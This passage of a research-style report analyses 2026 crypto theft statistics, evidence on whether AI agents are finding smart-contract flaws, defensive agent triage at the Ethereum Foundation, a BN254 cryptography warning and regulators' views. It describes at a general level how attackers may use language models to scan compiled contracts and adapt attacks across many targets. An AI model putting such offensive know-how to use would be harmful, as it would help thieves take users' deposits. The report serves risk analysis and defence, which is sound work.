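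Two security companies also publish incident counts. Beosin counted 187 incidents in the first half of 2026, 107.7 percent more than a year earlier (*2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report*, 2026). CertiK counted 344 in the same six months, according to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026).

| Tracker | Period | Incidents | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefiLlama | 2025 | 111 | About $2.9B |
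| DefiLlama | January–April 2026 | 68 | About $0.8B |
| Beosin | January–June 2025 | About 90 | About $2.1B |
| Beosin | January–June 2026 | 187 | $1.39B |
| CertiK | January–June 2026 | 344 | Over $1.3B |

The trackers differ in what they include. Beosin counts only stolen assets that it can trace on a blockchain, and leaves out minor phishing and undisclosed theft by insiders. But it includes $282 million that scammers took from one Bitcoin holder and $150 million lost in a fraud at an exchange. Neither is on the security company PeckShield's list of the ten largest hacks of 2026, although both were large enough. CertiK includes phishing. SlowMist's tracker also lists events with no known loss or cause.

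Incident counts from different trackers are therefore not comparable. For October 2026, EconoTimes' *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026) describes one tally of 45 incidents and another of 56. CertiK's October count must have been about 96, because *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that CertiK counted 63 incidents in November, 34.4 percent fewer than the month before. Yet all three trackers put October's losses at about $6.5 billion, so the incidents that some include and others omit are mostly small. A tracker that starts looking harder for small thefts will therefore report more incidents even if the number of thefts hasn't changed.

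Annual losses depend mostly on a few huge thefts. *Crypto Hacks Drop 15% Year-to-Date, over $70 Million Lost in November* (Kirui, 2024) reports losses of $1.48 billion for 2024 up to late November. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) reports $2.51 billion for 2025 and $8.74 billion for 2026 up to early November. The 2026 figure includes about $6.3 billion from a single theft at the exchange Binance in late October, and the 2025 figure includes $1.4 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit. Excluding only the Binance theft, losses were similar in the two years. Excluding both thefts, they more than doubled from 2025 to 2026.

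These totals also don't subtract recovered funds. CertiK's total for 2026 had reached $9.2 billion by the end of October, according to 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026). Subtracting frozen and returned money reduces the October figure from $6.5 billion to $3.47 billion.

InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026) reports that, by PeckShield's count, ten hacks caused 92.3 percent of the $8.6 billion in losses from January to October. Many small AI-assisted exploits would barely change such a total. The average exploit in CertiK's November data caused a loss of $632,000, so 300 more of that size would add about $190 million, or 2 percent.

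### The case that AI is behind the rise

The best evidence of AI use in attacks is a rise in exploits of old code. CertiK found that in the first half of 2026, thieves exploited flaws in 73 contracts that had been running for at least a year, compared with 45 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate more than tripled. Natalie Newson, an investigator at CertiK, told Cointelegraph that she looks for such changes in behaviour because direct proof of AI use is hard to get.

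Cheaper scanning should produce this change. The change also seems larger than the general rise in attacks, because Beosin found only 49 percent more attacks on flawed contracts than a year earlier. However, that comparison mixes two trackers, and the number of old contracts grows every year. A thief who learns of one flaw can also search for copies of the same code without AI.

Beosin reports 33 attacks on outdated contracts on BNB Chain, each costing between $10,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars. It states as fact that attackers use AI to find these contracts, but doesn't explain how it knows.

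Sully Hanif, head of UK public sector at Chainalysis, which sells blockchain data and tracing tools, told Cointelegraph that attackers are using language models to analyse contracts at scale when the developers never published the source code. Anyone can read the compiled instructions of these contracts on the blockchain, but working out what they do is slow for a person and much faster with a language model. Chainalysis identified $36.7 million stolen from protocols with such contracts.

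The thefts are real, but the figure doesn't show what tools the thieves used, and software for analysing compiled contracts existed before capable agents did. An increase over earlier years, or relative to thefts from contracts with published code, would be better evidence of AI use. The amount is also small. Even if thieves had taken all of it in the first half of 2026, it would be less than 3 percent of CertiK's total.

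Immunefi's chief executive has blamed AI models for a "vulnerability apocalypse" in crypto security, according to a Cointelegraph headline that gives no figures. Immunefi runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, and these are easier to sell when the teams behind protocols are worried. The number of reported flaws could also rise sharply while losses from theft fall, if friendly researchers report most of the flaws that AI finds.

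Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer* reports that Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of the security firm OpenZeppelin, advised friends and family to leave DeFi, including its largest lending protocols, mainly because of the skill of coding agents. OpenZeppelin sells audits, so it may gain from such warnings, but it would lose customers if everyone followed his advice. His argument is about what agents can do, which the controlled tests measure better.

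### Why attribution is difficult

A theft looks the same on the blockchain whether a person or an AI agent planned it. Trackers classify thefts by how the thief took the money. SlowMist, for example, files each event under a method such as a contract vulnerability or a leaked private key, and neither label indicates whether the thief used AI.

Investigators therefore rely on patterns. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken told DL News (*Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*) that his company sees identical attempts against many contracts at once, with attackers probing thousands in minutes. This is good evidence of automation but weak evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can repeat one attack thousands of times. An agent that adapted its attack to each contract would make more varied attempts.

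The same problem affects individual cases. The protocol Truebit lost $26 million through a pricing flaw in code more than five years old. Gabi Urrutia of Halborn, another security firm, called it a likely candidate for AI help because agents make old code easy to search. Nobody has confirmed this, and a person could have found the flaw without AI. If investigators count every attack on old code as probable AI use, they can't cite those attacks as evidence that AI use is growing.

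OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, links AI to the thefts from Kelp, Drift and Zerion. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, so it adds no new evidence, and the page warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. Three months later, Cointelegraph concluded that thieves could have carried out the year's biggest thefts without AI. A count of AI-driven attacks based on the monitor may therefore include cases where journalists only suspected that AI was used.

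Better evidence would have to come from the attacker's side, for example from a seized computer or an AI company's records of what a customer asked its model to do. Ajayi wants standard logs of agents' actions. These would help with agents that run on a company's servers, but a thief who runs an openly available model on private machines has no reason to keep a log.

### Where the largest losses began

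None of the five token failures that Li and Xu reconstructed began with a flaw in a smart contract. Two began with attacks, rsETH through a forged bridge message and USR through a stolen key. An agent that reads contract code, however capable, would not have found an opening in most of these cases.

Sentora attributes over 80 percent of the money lost in the first four months of 2026 to failures of access control, such as stolen keys and badly managed administrator rights, although these made up under 18 percent of incidents. The other 56 or so exploits lost less than $3 million each on average, by its figures. Hacken's report for the second quarter attributes 88 percent of losses to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure.

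That second percentage depends heavily on the Kelp theft, which accounts for about 38 percent of the quarter's losses. Hacken counts it as an infrastructure failure. Beosin seems to have counted it as a contract flaw, because its totals for stolen keys and social engineering are too small to include a theft of that size. Reclassifying Kelp as a contract flaw would reduce Hacken's share from 88 to about 50 percent. Hacken's classification is better supported, since Kelp's bridge released the tokens after its single verifier approved a forged message.

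The November data need a similar correction. Rivas calculates that the average wallet theft in CertiK's data cost nearly 30 times as much as the average code exploit. That average appears to include CertiK's largest case, a $133 million attack on the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, in which thieves made transfers from the bank's own account. CertiK must have counted it as a wallet theft, because no other category is large enough to include it. Without the bank, the average wallet theft still cost about 12 times as much as the average code exploit.

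Flawed code can also cause very large losses. In September 2026, thieves used a software error to take 4,000 Bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from Liquid Network, according to InternetUA. They returned $285 million after negotiations. The theft was the third-largest on PeckShield's list, ahead of those at Drift and Kelp.

A stolen key doesn't rule out AI either, because criminals can use language models and faked video calls to trick employees into giving up access. Chainalysis found that scams using AI earned $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for others. This may partly be because large, well-organised gangs are probably quicker to adopt AI. The evidence on keys therefore counts against AI-discovered contract flaws as the main source of losses, but it gives little indication of how much AI-assisted deception contributes.

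### Other explanations for the rise

Growth in deposits can't explain the increase in 2026, because deposits fell. DL News put them at $130 billion earlier in the year, and they had fallen to about $84 billion by the end of October. Lower token prices caused some of that drop, but they also reduce what a thief earns.

More blockchains and protocols give thieves more targets, but steady growth in targets would more likely produce a gradual rise in exploits than a near-doubling of the monthly rate within a year. The exposure network that Wu and colleagues mapped had already grown many times over by the start of 2025, while the annual number of exploits stayed fairly low.

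State-backed groups account for much of the money stolen. According to Fortune (2025), the FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft, which by Chainalysis's count made up roughly 40 percent of all crypto stolen in 2025. The analysis firm Elliptic linked the Binance theft to North Korea, and Hacken did the same for the Drift and Kelp thefts. These groups are unlikely to be behind dozens of attacks worth tens of thousands of dollars each, so they probably don't explain the rise in small incidents.

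Contract exploits cannot explain the whole increase in incidents either. By Beosin's figures, they rose from about 63 to 94, which accounts for 31 of the 97 additional incidents. Their share of all incidents fell from about 70 to 50 percent. If AI agents that find contract flaws were the main cause of the increase, that share should have risen, unless AI helped other kinds of theft even more.

In mid-2026, Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the investment firm Dragonfly, called fears of an AI hacking wave a "false alarm". He argued that less was being stolen per month than before and that the median hack had become smaller. Dragonfly invests in crypto companies, so it benefits if people aren't alarmed. His first point counts against predictions of larger losses. But the second is consistent with an AI hacking wave, because agents that make small contracts profitable to attack would also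 lower the median.

The timing gives his side more support. CertiK counted an average of 57 incidents a month in the first half of 2026 and 63 in November, down from a higher count in October. Meanwhile, the amount that agents could take in controlled tests had been doubling every month or two. Real incidents have not grown at a similar rate so far, perhaps because thieves lack access to the best models or because defenders are fixing flaws first.

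AI has probably made attacks on old and minor contracts more common. CertiK's figures on old code are hard to explain otherwise, and they are what one would expect if searching for flaws took little effort. There is much weaker evidence that flaws discovered by AI caused the year's largest losses.

### What defenders have found

The clearest account of defensive use comes from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026), written by a member of its security team, describes running many agents at once on software the network depends on. Some agents suggest specific ways the code could fail, others try to produce those failures, and a third group checks the results and removes duplicates. The agents share their work through a common store of files, and no central program assigns tasks.

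The agents found a flaw in gossipsub, a component that passes messages between the computers running Ethereum. An attacker could have used it to crash one of these computers remotely. Unchained explains that this could have taken a validator offline until its operator restarted it. The developers fixed the flaw before the Foundation described it in July 2026. The discovery is good evidence that agents can find serious flaws in heavily used software, but it is not a direct example of a prevented theft, because the flaw threatened the network's operation rather than anyone's deposits.

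Most of the agents' reports were wrong, duplicates or outside the scope of the search. Three kinds of false report kept coming back:

- The program crashed only in a version that developers use for testing, and the released version carried on normally.
- The agent's demonstration fed the code a value that no real attacker could get past earlier checks.
- A mathematical proof about the code was valid but trivial, because it would have held whatever the code did.

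Each came with a confident explanation and often a working demonstration, so a hurried reader could have believed it. The Foundation's team now requires evidence that someone else can reproduce against the real code. It then asks whether an attacker could reach the flaw in normal use and how the cost of an attack compares with the damage, and a person makes the final decision.

Baxevanis gives no acceptance rate for the Foundation's own reports, arguing that it would reflect the code more than the method. He cites a project at Anthropic in which an agent produced about a thousand reports on Python software. Experts reviewed the top-ranked reports and judged about 86 percent of them valid. Because those reports were selected by rank, the figure can't be used to estimate how many of the original thousand were valid.

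Checking a suspected flaw probably takes more work for defenders than for thieves. A thief can test a planned exploit on a private copy of the blockchain and discard it if it makes no money. Defenders have to work out whether a reported flaw is dangerous even when nobody has yet found a way to profit from it, and if they wrongly dismiss it, the flaw stays unfixed.

Few other results have been published. DL News reports that Octane Security used its AI tool to find a serious flaw in Nethermind, one of the programs that run Ethereum. Octane sells the tool, and one success is weak evidence of how well it works without the number of failed or false reports. The trackers can't fill this gap because they don't count flaws that are repaired before an attack, so defenders could be preventing many thefts that never appear in the counts.

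Baxevanis reports that almost none of the flaws agents report in mature, heavily audited code survive checking, while less-explored code yields more that do. He also finds that a single agent session is poor at spotting failures that arise from a series of steps, each valid on its own. His team has agents propose promising sequences, then runs those sequences through conventional test software that tracks how each step changes the system.

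## What automated exploit discovery would change in a cascade

Research on contagion between protocols has so far been separate from tests of AI agents. Li and Xu, Tovanich and colleagues, and Shu and colleagues all start with a token or protocol that has already failed, whatever the cause. Researchers who test agents end the simulation once the agent has taken the money. None of these studies models how the rate at which agents find flaws affects the spread of losses.

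*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) connects AI agents with systemic risk, but its agents gather information, advise and trade rather than look for flaws. Gong's model relates features such as how much the agents differ from each other to outcomes such as volatility. The paper doesn't test the whole model, and its one empirical exercise looks at how market prices moved after announcements about what AI agents could do.

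Any claim that AI-found exploits would worsen cascades rests on indirect evidence. The claim depends on how often first failures occur, how many occur together, how fast they unfold and which protocols they hit. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, has raised similar concerns about the financial sector. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) has separate sections on faster discovery of flaws, the loss of defenders' time to react, and common exposures.

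### More first failures

Skilled attackers have always been scarce. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that this scarcity protected most software. Attackers either spent months on a few valuable targets or ran simple automated attacks against thousands. An agent can adapt its attack to each of those thousands, and because each attempt costs so little, it can profit even if most attempts fail. In early 2026, the best agent that Zhuo and colleagues listed for CVE-Bench, a test built from publicly reported software flaws, succeeded on only 12.5 percent of tasks, but by their reasoning even a success rate that low does not keep software safe.

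They write about software in general. The rise in thefts from protocols during 2026 fits their argument, especially the rise in attacks on old contracts, but nobody has shown that AI caused it.

A theft does not necessarily start a cascade. Agents that only read contract code could steal from many more contracts without causing more failures like the five that Li and Xu reconstructed, since none of those began with flawed code. Agents that break into company computers and steal keys are a greater concern. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to enter through neglected systems and then move to more sensitive ones, which is one way to reach a key. They support this prediction mostly with reasoning rather than recorded attacks.

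The rise could also be temporary. Existing contracts contain a limited number of flaws, and each exploit or repair leaves fewer to find. If agents work through these flaws quickly, thefts could rise for a year or two and then fall. But developers keep launching new contracts, and each stronger AI model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. A contagion model with a fixed failure rate would not capture either effect.

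### Several failures at once

Automated discovery could also bring failures closer together in time. A new model gives all its users the same new ability at once, so several thieves may find different flaws in the same week. They may also find the same flaw, as the two models in the SCONE-bench scan did. Researchers can't tell from monthly incident totals whether thefts now come in clusters, but they could check the dates of individual thefts.

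Two failures on the same day can cost less than the same two failures a year apart. If one pool accepts both tokens as collateral, borrowers can take its idle money only once when both tokens fail on the same day. If the failures are a year apart, new deposits could refill the pool in between, and the second failure could empty it again.

Joint failures are likely to do more harm through freezes and exhausted reserves than through new borrowing. A vault that could meet one wave of withdrawals may freeze if it faces two at once. Junior capital that would cover either of two losses may not cover both, which is why Chitra and colleagues' sparse design needs more of it when several types of collateral fail together.

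The most direct route to joint failure is a flaw in something that many protocols share. An attacker who finds it could use it against all of them, even if they have no claims on each other that would appear on an exposure map.

### The BN254 warning

On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that a shared component of this kind, an elliptic curve called BN254, should be treated as insecure. Elliptic curves are mathematical structures used in cryptography. Many contracts rely on BN254 to check zero-knowledge proofs, which let a user show that a statement is true without revealing the details behind it. For example, a user can prove that they own one of the deposits in a contract without revealing which one. Someone who could break the curve might be able to produce convincing proofs of false statements.

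Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the Foundation considers the curve vulnerable to today's computers, whereas the usual worry about elliptic curves had been future quantum computers. The Foundation also said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets are safe.

The applications at risk include services that hide who is paying whom. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026), an AI-written news report, adds some bridges and some rollups, which are blockchains that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. That list needs confirmation from a better source, but it strongly affects how far losses could spread. If nobody accepts claims on a privacy service as collateral, the losses from a theft would fall on its own users. A bridge that accepted a false proof could release tokens that back claims elsewhere,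 as Kelp's bridge did when it accepted a forged message.

It isn't clear how practical an attack is. According to Basis Desk, the Foundation advised users of one privacy service to withdraw over the coming weeks, which suggests it didn't expect thefts within hours. Public doubts about BN254 also predate the current AI agents, since cryptographers lowered their estimates of its strength in 2016.

The warning came a day after Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) describes the discovery as a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography that Anthropic identified in October and OpenAI largely reproduced in November.

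The timing makes a connection plausible but doesn't establish that AI produced the BN254 finding. Ordinary Ethereum wallets also rely on an elliptic curve, though a different one, and the Foundation considers them safe, so the two warnings may concern different weaknesses. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies won't publish their methods, which will make this hard for outsiders to check. Both companies say their findings are not an immediate threat to the public. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, agrees, but he was talking about the companies' findings, not BN254.

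Whatever its origin, the warning shows that a shared flaw, unlike a series of separate ones, can be announced to every affected team at once. This helps defenders, but it also gives every user a reason to leave at the same time. A service that only holds deposits can repay everyone, but a lending pool can pay out only the money it has not lent. A warning about a bridged token could therefore start a run on the pools that accept it before anyone has stolen anything. The msUSD failure began similarly, when outside checks on the token's reserves ended.

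### Faster attacks and slower people

Zhuo and colleagues warn of failures that spread through connected systems faster than people can respond. This can happen in DeFi without AI. The rsETH thief filled Aave's supply cap more than an hour before anyone there intervened, so filling it in one minute instead of 15 would have gained the thief little.

AI could matter more before and after that first burst of borrowing than during it. Before an attack, agents could shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which would make a late start even worse for defenders than Gervais and Zhou estimated.

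Zhuo and colleagues say that after a break-in, an agent can identify what is most valuable and adapt its next steps to the victim. If this also applies to protocols, actual losses could come closer to the worst cases that Li and Xu calculate. The rsETH thief, for example, took only about a seventh of Li and Xu's limit for new borrowing. A model that estimates typical losses from past thefts would then underestimate future losses. The worst case wouldn't change, because it depends on supply caps and available money rather than the thief's skill.

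Depositors may also use agents, and Gong's work is more relevant to this case. Agents that rely on the same data and similar models may all withdraw at once. A vault would then run out of idle money sooner, even if the first failure was small and no AI helped cause it.

Speed matters less in slow failures such as xUSD's, where people had days to act. Better monitoring might have helped there, and agents could monitor cheaply.

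The best defense against a fast attack is an automatic limit, such as a supply cap or a withdrawal rate limit. An agent with the power to pause a protocol could also act within seconds, but it would sometimes pause it by mistake. If it treated every fully lent-out market as an emergency, it would repeatedly lock out honest users over false alarms and might cause the panic its owners wanted to prevent.

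### Small targets and important ones

Zhuo and colleagues expect cheap attacks to reach the "long tail", the many small or neglected systems that were never worth a skilled attacker's time. They imagine an attacker who wants the most profit from a large number of victims and doesn't care which ones. The 33 attacks on outdated BNB Chain contracts that Beosin reported fit this description, whether or not the attackers used AI.

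Most such thefts probably can't start a cascade, because a small share of protocols has most of the connections in the network that Wu and colleagues mapped. Lenders are also unlikely to accept tokens from a neglected contract as collateral, because they want tokens that liquidators can sell.

However, the money in a contract is a poor measure of how many other contracts rely on it. A small exchange may supply the price that a large lender uses, or an old contract may wrap a token that many markets accept. USR and msUSD were not among the largest tokens, yet the failure of each froze markets that had not accepted it. A small protocol can therefore start a cascade if lenders accept its tokens or vaults connect it to other markets.

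Cheaper discovery and better discovery also affect different targets. A lower cost per scan adds little risk to a large lending protocol, which was already worth months of a skilled thief's time. The protocol becomes more vulnerable if an agent can find flaws that experts have missed. The cryptographic discoveries suggest that the strongest models can now help find weaknesses in some of the most carefully studied systems. The Ethereum Foundation's results are more mixed. Its agents found the gossipsub flaw, but almost none of their reports on heavily audited code prove valid.

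For cascades, then, the ability of the best models matters more than the falling cost of ordinary ones. Researchers who add each protocol's chance of having a flaw to their exposure maps could split that chance into one part that depends on cost and another that depends on ability.

Some attackers have motives other than profit. Zhuo and colleagues leave state-backed attackers out of their scenario, but the ESRB's note has a section on geopolitics. A state that wanted disruption could choose a protocol because many others rely on it, even if it held little money to steal. The damage would be closer to the worst case in the bank models than to the average.

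### Whether defenders can be faster

The best reason to expect AI to make protocols safer is that it can help developers remove flaws before launch, so those flaws can't cause a first failure. Developers can scan their code before thieves see it, and they know what the code should do. If their agents are as good as the thieves' agents, they should find most of the same flaws first.

Defenders can prevent cascades without repairing everything. If they start with the bridges, oracles and tokens that many protocols rely on, the risk of a cascade could fall even while the number of thefts rises. Exposure maps would help them choose what to repair first, provided the maps included bridges and oracles.

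This advantage is much weaker for contracts already in use, because nobody can change the code of many of them. If someone finds a flaw in one of these, warning users to move their money also reveals to thieves that a flaw exists.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need agents that can attack, because tools that only look for suspicious code are poor at predicting what an attacker will do. They propose keeping these agents in isolated, audited test environments and passing what the agents learn to other agents that can only defend. They don't trust safeguards built into models, since an attacker who runs an open model can remove them. That is a good reason not to rely on safeguards alone, but safeguards can still give defenders time if thieves can't run the strongest models on their own machines.

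Early access is probably the most valuable head start. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They justify testing models before release partly by saying that it "gives defenders time to act". Advance warning works best when the recipient can order a change, but a protocol may have an anonymous team, decide changes by a slow vote, or have no one in charge.

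Defenders also need to decide quickly without making bad repairs. Banco de España (2026), Spain's central bank, warns that banks will need to make decisions faster to benefit from AI in defence, and that the technical quality of the fixes is uncertain. Agents in CyberChainBench made faulty repairs, which justifies the caution about quality. The bank concludes that whether AI will help attack or defence more "remains uncertain".

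For protocols, that seems right for new code but too hopeful for old code that nobody can change. Defenders would be faster overall if they got the best models before thieves did, if developers ran those models before every launch, and if caps and rate limits contained the damage from the bugs they missed.

### What financial authorities have warned about

European authorities have issued increasingly serious warnings about AI and cyberattacks during 2026. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) called the most capable AI models a source of systemic risk to the EU's financial system, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The ESRB wants operators of important payment and settlement systems to review their defences. The European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the chief executives of large euro-area banks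 on the same day to explain what its supervisors expect, according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*, a notice from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA.

The ECB followed in November with Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), a special feature in its twice-yearly review of financial stability. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the feature argues that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster while protection becomes more expensive. It also argues that even banks with strong security are at risk, because they have unequal access to advanced models and depend on outside providers. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also mentions heavy reliance on a small group of providers.

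Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (EconoTimes, 2026). The ECB's latest supervisory review helps explain her concern, since it found deficiencies at 92 percent of lenders and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). These figures measure banks' preparedness, not the damage AI has done.

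International bodies had already listed some of these dangers. Gong cites work from 2023 to 2025 by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, and by the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements. Their concerns include shared providers, AI models that behave alike, weak governance and cyber risk.

All these warnings are about banks, payment systems and other traditional financial institutions. They support the view that AI is changing the threat, but they are weak evidence about cascades between protocols. A bank can often stop or reverse a suspicious payment, and it may be able to borrow from a central bank in an emergency. A protocol usually can do neither, so a faster attack could do more harm there, but a protocol's rules can limit withdrawals automatically.

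### How losses could pass between protocols and banks

Stablecoins are the clearest link between DeFi and ordinary finance, because issuers of dollar stablecoins often keep their reserves in bank deposits and short-term government debt. In the USDC panic of March 2023, trouble at Silicon Valley Bank spread to DeFi protocols because USDC's issuer held some of its reserves there.

Losses could also travel the other way, from lending pools to banks, but it would take several steps. When a thief borrows USDC from a lending pool and never repays it, the pool's depositors lose money, but the reserves behind USDC are still there. Banks would be affected only if many people then exchanged their stablecoins for dollars. The issuer would have to withdraw deposits or sell government debt, and a bank that relied heavily on those deposits could run short of cash. After the rsETH theft, depositors withdrew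 large amounts of stablecoins from Aave, but that alone did not require the issuers to pay out any dollars.

A bank could also lose money directly if it held a failed token, accepted one as collateral or lent to a fund that did. For now, the largest banks lend far more than Aave does, which limits how much DeFi losses could hurt them. A smaller bank that specialised in serving crypto companies would be much more exposed.

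Banks and protocols can also suffer losses from the same cause without passing them to each other. They may rent servers from the same provider or depend on the same cryptography. An exposure network of loans and token holdings would show no link between them, yet both could fail in the same week. Contagion models need to treat the shared cause as a common shock, because cutting the financial links between banks and protocols would not prevent it.

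The two sides would also recover differently. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027, and a bank can order its staff and suppliers to do the same. A contract that cannot update its code will keep using the old cryptography for as long as its blockchain runs, and its users can protect their money only by withdrawing it.
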